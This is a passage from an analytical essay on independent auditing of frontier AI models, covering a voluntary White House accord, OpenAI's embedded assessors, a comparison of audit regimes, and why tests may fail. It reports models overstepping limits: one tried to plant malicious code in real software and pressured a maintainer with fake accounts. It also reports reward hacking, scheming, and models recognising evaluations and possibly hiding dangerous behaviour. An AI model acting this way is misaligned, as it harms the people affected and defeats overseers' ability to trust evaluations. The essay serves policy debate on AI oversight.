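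So the auditors will arrive a month before the standards are due. Stan notes that the auditors have no set date to finish and that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

### Who counts as an auditor

The accord doesn't say who is qualified to be an auditor or what makes one independent. The best-known critic of this omission is Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited assessments of AI. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review. Another might agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks, and customers would wrongly assume that the favourable report covered the whole system.

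Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent checks on the assessors' quality. Desai's objection to the accord is sound. Andersen would have met its requirement of an independent external auditor, since nothing in the text forbids an auditor from selling consulting to the same client. Tighter rules would, however, favour established firms like Schellman over a small non-profit.

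She also thinks that neither technical evaluators nor traditional assurance firms are automatically qualified to judge a whole AI system. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers might use them, while assurance firms know how to examine a company's controls and records. The American accountants' professional body and the AI Underwriting Company are trying to combine these skills in a new service, which offers an accountant's examination of a company's controls together with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

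AI developers may set the standards themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027 that would operate without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They know the technology better than any regulator and could write standards faster. But if they also define who counts as independent, they will have written the rules for their own examiners. American accountants wrote their own auditing standards until the Enron scandal, when Congress gave the job to the PCAOB.

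### The case for a voluntary start

Trump's argument for self-policing is partly practical. According to Duball, he told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, and that the Justice Department, FBI and CIA would catch people who misused them. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Huang said that safety and innovation do not conflict.

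The executives claimed less for the accord than Sacks did, and Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. The accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, and that the companies will carry them out either way.

The best argument for starting this way is speed. The companies are due to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while most measures in one bill before Congress would not begin for 18 months. Lawmakers could also learn from early audits what kind of access and which tests are worth requiring. New York City's experience shows that even a binding law can produce very few audits if nobody enforces it.

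The opposite case rests mostly on the companies' behavior before they signed. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Executives may well also dismiss warnings from an internal safety team, the accord's second layer. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR, as Duball reports, that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

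Starting with voluntary audits is better than waiting, provided they produce evidence outsiders can use. If the reports go only to board committees, Congress will learn little from them and the public nothing.

### OpenAI's first assessors

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it presents as meeting its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that claim plausible and welcomes the choice of partners. But he points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on September 12 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the programme appears "much more restrictive" than that.

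The four projects differ a lot. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and expects to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating.

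Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and improve training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down. A reasonable outsider would hesitate to call a recent takeover target an independent auditor, though refusing so much money may show some independence.

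The publication terms are better than many earlier ones. Apollo Research will publish two reports, including the questions it could not answer. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. Accountants ask managers for similar written statements, and may have to withhold an opinion if managers refuse.

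OpenAI still wrote most of the framework. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is normal for security flaws, because an attacker could use them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and settling disputes.

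Limited access may matter more than any of these terms. Researchers from a group called Nightingale warned that the restrictions could prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that happens, Apollo Research at least has the right to tell readers why. Its project comes close in length and access to the second of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

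### Five regimes compared

In all five regimes, the company chooses its own examiner, if it has one. No regime makes the examiner specifically liable to people who rely on a false report, so the liability column shows only what the company risks.

| Regime | Who picks and pays | Access right | Rotation | Liability | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employer or software seller | None specified for the auditor | None | $500 to $1,500 per violation | Summary of results on the employer's website |
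| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platform | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | New auditor after ten years in a row | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Report, minus confidential parts, within three months |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developer | Promised by signatories; the Commission can demand access for itself or its experts | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act, whichever is higher | Reports to the Commission; public summary where needed |
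| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developer, if it uses an evaluator at all | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million, then $3 million, in New York | Developer describes its use of outside evaluators |
| White House accord | Developer | None specified | None | None | None required; reports go to a board committee |

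## How AI models differ from accounts, drugs and the climate

Lawmakers in Europe and New York assumed that methods from financial auditing would also work on technology companies, and some researchers defend the comparison. Raji and colleagues argue that research on other kinds of audit can supply much of what debates about auditing algorithms lack. Stein and colleagues compared nine regimes and found that public bodies do more of the auditing themselves where risks are severe and uncertain, checks are expensive and the information is sensitive. They recommend the same for the deepest tests of advanced AI. But they did not measure whether the audits work, so their findings can't show that a rule from aviation would help in AI.

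A sceptic can argue that independence, access and the other devices make findings believable elsewhere only because of conditions that AI lacks:

- Auditors and their readers agree on the standard.
- Serious mistakes come to light later.
- A drug or a set of accounts stays the same whether or not anyone is examining it.
- It also changes slowly, so a finding remains true for a while.
- The IPCC works from published science, which anyone can look up.

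If all five conditions fail for AI, even an honest, independent evaluator with full access might produce reports of little value.

### An auditor without a standard

An auditor who takes no money from anyone in AI and can read every file, question every employee and run any test still can't certify that a model is "not dangerous" if she has no standard to apply. She can certify facts, such as that the model took over a test network in six of ten runs and that the developer reported every run. But nobody has agreed how many successes, on what kind of network, would make a model dangerous. She could choose a threshold herself, but her independence wouldn't make it the right one.

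Financial auditors seldom have this problem. Under the 3% rule that Enron relied on, investigators could say definitely that Chewco had failed to qualify as a separate entity. Without any rule, they could only have described Chewco and left readers to decide whose debts it held. (Enron also designed its entities around the rule, so a precise standard has its own dangers.)

Nearly all the audit schemes that Raji and colleagues surveyed had specific standards. Inspectors of organic farms, for example, apply a federal standard. Raji and colleagues warn about audits of companies' environmental, social and governance records, which can cover anything from global warming to executives' pay. Because the subject is so vague, a certificate may be "cheap talk". Brundage and colleagues found no set of criteria for auditing AI that was both universally accepted and detailed enough to use, so AI auditing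 is closer to these audits than to organic farm inspections.

Developers set thresholds, but outsiders often can't tell what would cross them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its model Mythos 5.2 has not reached the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but asks what result would have shown that it had. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Readers can't tell whether an estimate of 30 days would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

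A number doesn't always settle the matter either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September, gives a reason for not rating the model's ability to automate AI research higher. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated its threshold as crossed. Honest people can easily disagree when the estimate is so close to two.

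The best reply is that an auditor can still check a company against its own published claims. If a developer says it tests every model before its staff may use it, the auditor can compare the dates of the tests with the dates of first use, without having to define "dangerous". This would catch broken promises, but the company can also change its promises. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. The revisions may well be improvements. An auditor could report the results under both the old and the new thresholds so that readers can see whether the change affected them.

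Standards can also come after audits. In 1933, American law began to require audits of companies selling shares to the public, but the accountants' professional body did not issue its first official bulletin on accounting rules until 1939. The lack of an agreed threshold limits what an AI auditor can certify now, so the opinions should be narrow, but it is a weak reason to have no audits.

### Mistakes that may never come to light

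Enron's bankruptcy exposed bad audits by Andersen, and Wirecard's exposed bad audits by EY. After a drug goes on sale, doctors and patients report side effects to regulators. An AI test meant to warn of a rare catastrophe gets no such correction, because if no catastrophe follows a clean report, the test may have been right or may have missed a danger that happened not to cause harm.

A good record proves little about the safety of AI models. Suppose developers release 30 models, evaluators clear them all and no catastrophe follows. If each model carried the same independent risk of catastrophe, the upper limit on that risk, at 95% confidence, would still be nearly 10% per model (1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095). Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless releases. By then the early models would be so much weaker than the latest that their record would be poor evidence of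 its safety.

Smaller failures can fill part of the gap. In July 2026 AISI discovered that models had acted against real people outside its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into real software and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but investigated why the model had behaved this way. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which Anthropic published separately on the same day in October, reports that the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs.

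The near miss changed at least one official judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. However, AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic had also warned in June that the model sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions", so the incident was not a complete surprise. Any estimate of how often such near misses would lead to a catastrophe is still a guess.

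Evaluators can also check an old test against a later, stronger one. Anthropic, for example, used to check its models' simulated training tasks for loopholes that reward cheating. While training Mythos 5.1, it found that some tasks were rewarding destructive shortcuts, and it audited all the tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. About half of them encouraged cheating or made it easy. Anthropic says its earlier checks had used weaker models, which couldn't find some of the loopholes, and that it had not rechecked old tasks after improving its methods.

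The same approach could roughly estimate the sensitivity of a dangerous-capability test. If a stronger test later shows that ten old models had a dangerous ability, and the original test flagged only six of them, the original test's sensitivity on those models was 60%. The true figure could be lower, because both tests may have missed the same models. Developers would have to keep old models available for this, which costs little compared with training new ones. The approach would help most with abilities that show up in a simulation, and least with a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm.

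### Models that recognise tests

A drug works the same way in a trial as it does at home, but people behave differently, which is why patients and doctors in drug trials often aren't told who is getting the placebo. AI models can also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use if they detect the test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, and they did not measure whether models act on what they notice.

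Other researchers look inside the model for signs that it has detected a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that found such signs in about 26% of the problems in a programming test and 16% of a test of destructive behaviour, but in under 1% of real conversations. The model's output often didn't mention the detection, so an evaluator who reads only the output would miss many of these cases.

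Anthropic reported that 43% of the records from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. For three earlier models, the figures were 32% to 36%. These numbers come from a post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The omission is serious because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, behave worse because it expects no real consequences, or behave the same.

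The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour rose when researchers suppressed models' reasoning about being in a test, and fell when they added such reasoning. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not their output stated that they were in a test. Both findings could be right, since a model's statements about a test may be a poor guide to what influences its behaviour.

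Recognition lowers a test's sensitivity if dangerous models hide what they would otherwise do. Let s be the sensitivity when the model does not recognise the test, r the chance that a dangerous model recognises it, and h the chance that it then hides the danger. The sensitivity falls to

s × (1 − r × h)

With invented values of s = 0.9, r = 0.8 and h = 0.5, it falls from 90% to 54%. The pessimist who starts with a doubt of 40% and trusts the tester completely would then still have a doubt of about 24% after a clean report, instead of 7%. If models recognise every test but never change their behaviour, h is zero and the figure stays at 90%.

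Repeating a test may not help if the model can recognise it. If a model that doesn't recognise the test misbehaves in 30% of runs, ten runs will catch it at least once about 97% of the time. But a model that recognises the test every time and behaves well will show no misbehaviour even in a thousand runs. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove a related point, that an average score can hide a difference between behaviour in tests and in real use. Over an equal mix of the two settings, a model that behaves properly in every test and never in real use scores 50%, the same as a model that behaves properly half the time in both.

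In their worked example, a developer promises that its model will scheme, meaning covertly work against its instructions, in no more than 10% of cases. The model schemes in 5% of test runs, so it passes. If other evidence suggests that the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the estimated rate in real use is 25%, which exceeds the promised limit even though the developer reported the test honestly.

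When a model may have recognised a test, a finding that it can do something is much more reliable than a report of no problems or a finding about how it tends to behave. A model that breaks into a realistic network during a test has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test.

Other machines have behaved differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly monitor real use. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around controls or overstepping its permissions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. But it would be too dangerous to rely on real use to find out whether a model would help a terrorist.

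Li and colleagues want evaluators to publish, alongside each test's results, a measure of how recognisable the test is. Vishwarupe and colleagues want them to compare behaviour in test-like and realistic settings, then limit their claims to what the comparison supports. An evaluator can also decline to give an opinion, as a financial auditor would without good evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that at least one evaluator has done so because the model appeared to recognise the test.

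### The shelf life of a finding

A company's accounts for 2025 describe a year that is over, and a drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades. By contrast, Anthropic released four AI models between June and November 2026 (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2), with only three weeks between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

Evaluators struggle to keep up with new AI models. On November 9, METR (2026) published observations of Mythos 5.2 that it had made 47 days earlier on an early version of the model. It referred readers to a newer assessment that it had already published, based on much more internal information. Two months earlier, Jones (2026) reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anyone relying on AISI's tests of Mythos 5 had to guess whether the results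 still applied to Mythos 5.1.

A new version doesn't always need a completely new assessment. In its report on Opus 5.5, Anthropic carried over the August conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. That may be reasonable for a small improvement, but readers need to know which facts the old conclusion depended on and whether they are still true.

Brundage and colleagues expect some audit findings to become misleading "within days or weeks", and want every finding to carry expiry conditions. An evaluator would name the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it, and state which changes would invalidate the finding. If the evaluator cleared a model that had no internet access, the finding would lapse if the developer connected the model to the internet, trained it further or removed a safeguard. It should also lapse if somebody published a much better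 way of drawing out the model's abilities, because that can make a model more dangerous in practice even if the model hasn't changed. An end date, perhaps six months away, would cover changes nobody had thought to list.

Event-triggered review means that particular events, such as a release or a serious incident, start a new examination. Brundage and colleagues combine it with slower and faster kinds of checking:

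| What the finding depends on | How it changes | How to keep it current |
|---|---|---|
| Management, safety culture, security | Slowly | Thorough assessment once or twice a year |
| Training runs, new releases, serious incidents | In separate steps | Review after each event |
| Settings, behaviour in use, users' habits | Constantly | Automatic monitoring with alerts |

Other industries already require new approval for some changes. An American drug maker must get the FDA's approval before making a major change to its manufacturing process, and an aviation company must seek an amendment to its certificate if changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements. The hard part for AI is deciding which changes are big enough to require a new evaluation. If every small update invalidated earlier findings, the few available evaluators would spend nearly all their time repeating evaluations. But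 if findings lapsed only when a model was renamed, developers could change a model a great deal and avoid a new evaluation by keeping its name. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how big a change must be.

### Evidence that only the developer has

IPCC reports cite published research, so critics can read the same papers and dispute the IPCC's interpretation. AI developers keep much of the evidence about their models private. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this, but readers still can't check most of the evidence it used.

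Published results are often hard to check too. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, gathered about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Only one organisation had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Nearly all the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Most of these benchmarks do not measure danger, but there is little reason to think that secret safety tests are easier to check.

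This difference weakens the comparison with the IPCC more than the comparisons with auditors and drug trials. Auditors and the FDA routinely work from private records, and their readers rely on the examiner's right to see them. A panel that only summarises published AI research would repeat any bias in what developers chose to publish. Even a balanced panel would have overrated antidepressants if it had read only the medical journals, because they left out many failed trials. Some members of an AI panel could read confidential evidence under secrecy rules, but everyone else would then have to trust those members, as shareholders trust an auditor.

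### What an honest tester can't fix

Independence makes a tester more likely to report what it finds. It does much less to make a test valid, which means that the test measures what people think it measures, under conditions close enough to real life. A tester can report everything it finds and still miss any danger its test can't detect.

METR has acknowledged this limit. The Decoder reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that it had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR said the estimate was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from those tests alone. Making METR more independent would not by itself make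 its tasks harder.

A pessimist may think that present tests would detect only one dangerous model in ten. After a clean report, this pessimist would put the chance that the model is dangerous at 40% if the tester suppresses half of what it finds, and at 39% if the tester is perfectly honest. Better rules on fees, rotation and recruitment could therefore lower the estimate by at most one percentage point.

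An optimist who thinks the test measures the wrong thing has a similar reason to ignore its result. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) described sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do, some of whom noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Suppose an optimist believes that a test flags 90% of dangerous models but also 80% of safe ones. If the optimist put the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%, a flag would raise it to just under 6%, and a law requiring every developer to take the same test would only produce more flags that the optimist ignores.

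To change these readers' minds, evaluators need evidence about the tests. They could run the tests on models in which other researchers have planted a known danger, compare old results with later ones, and say plainly when a test is no longer informative. Anthropic did the last of these with a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign. The model scored in a range that the company associates with harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people.

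Someone independent should check how many dangers a developer's tests can catch, because a pessimist who doubts the developer's clean report will also doubt the developer's own figure.
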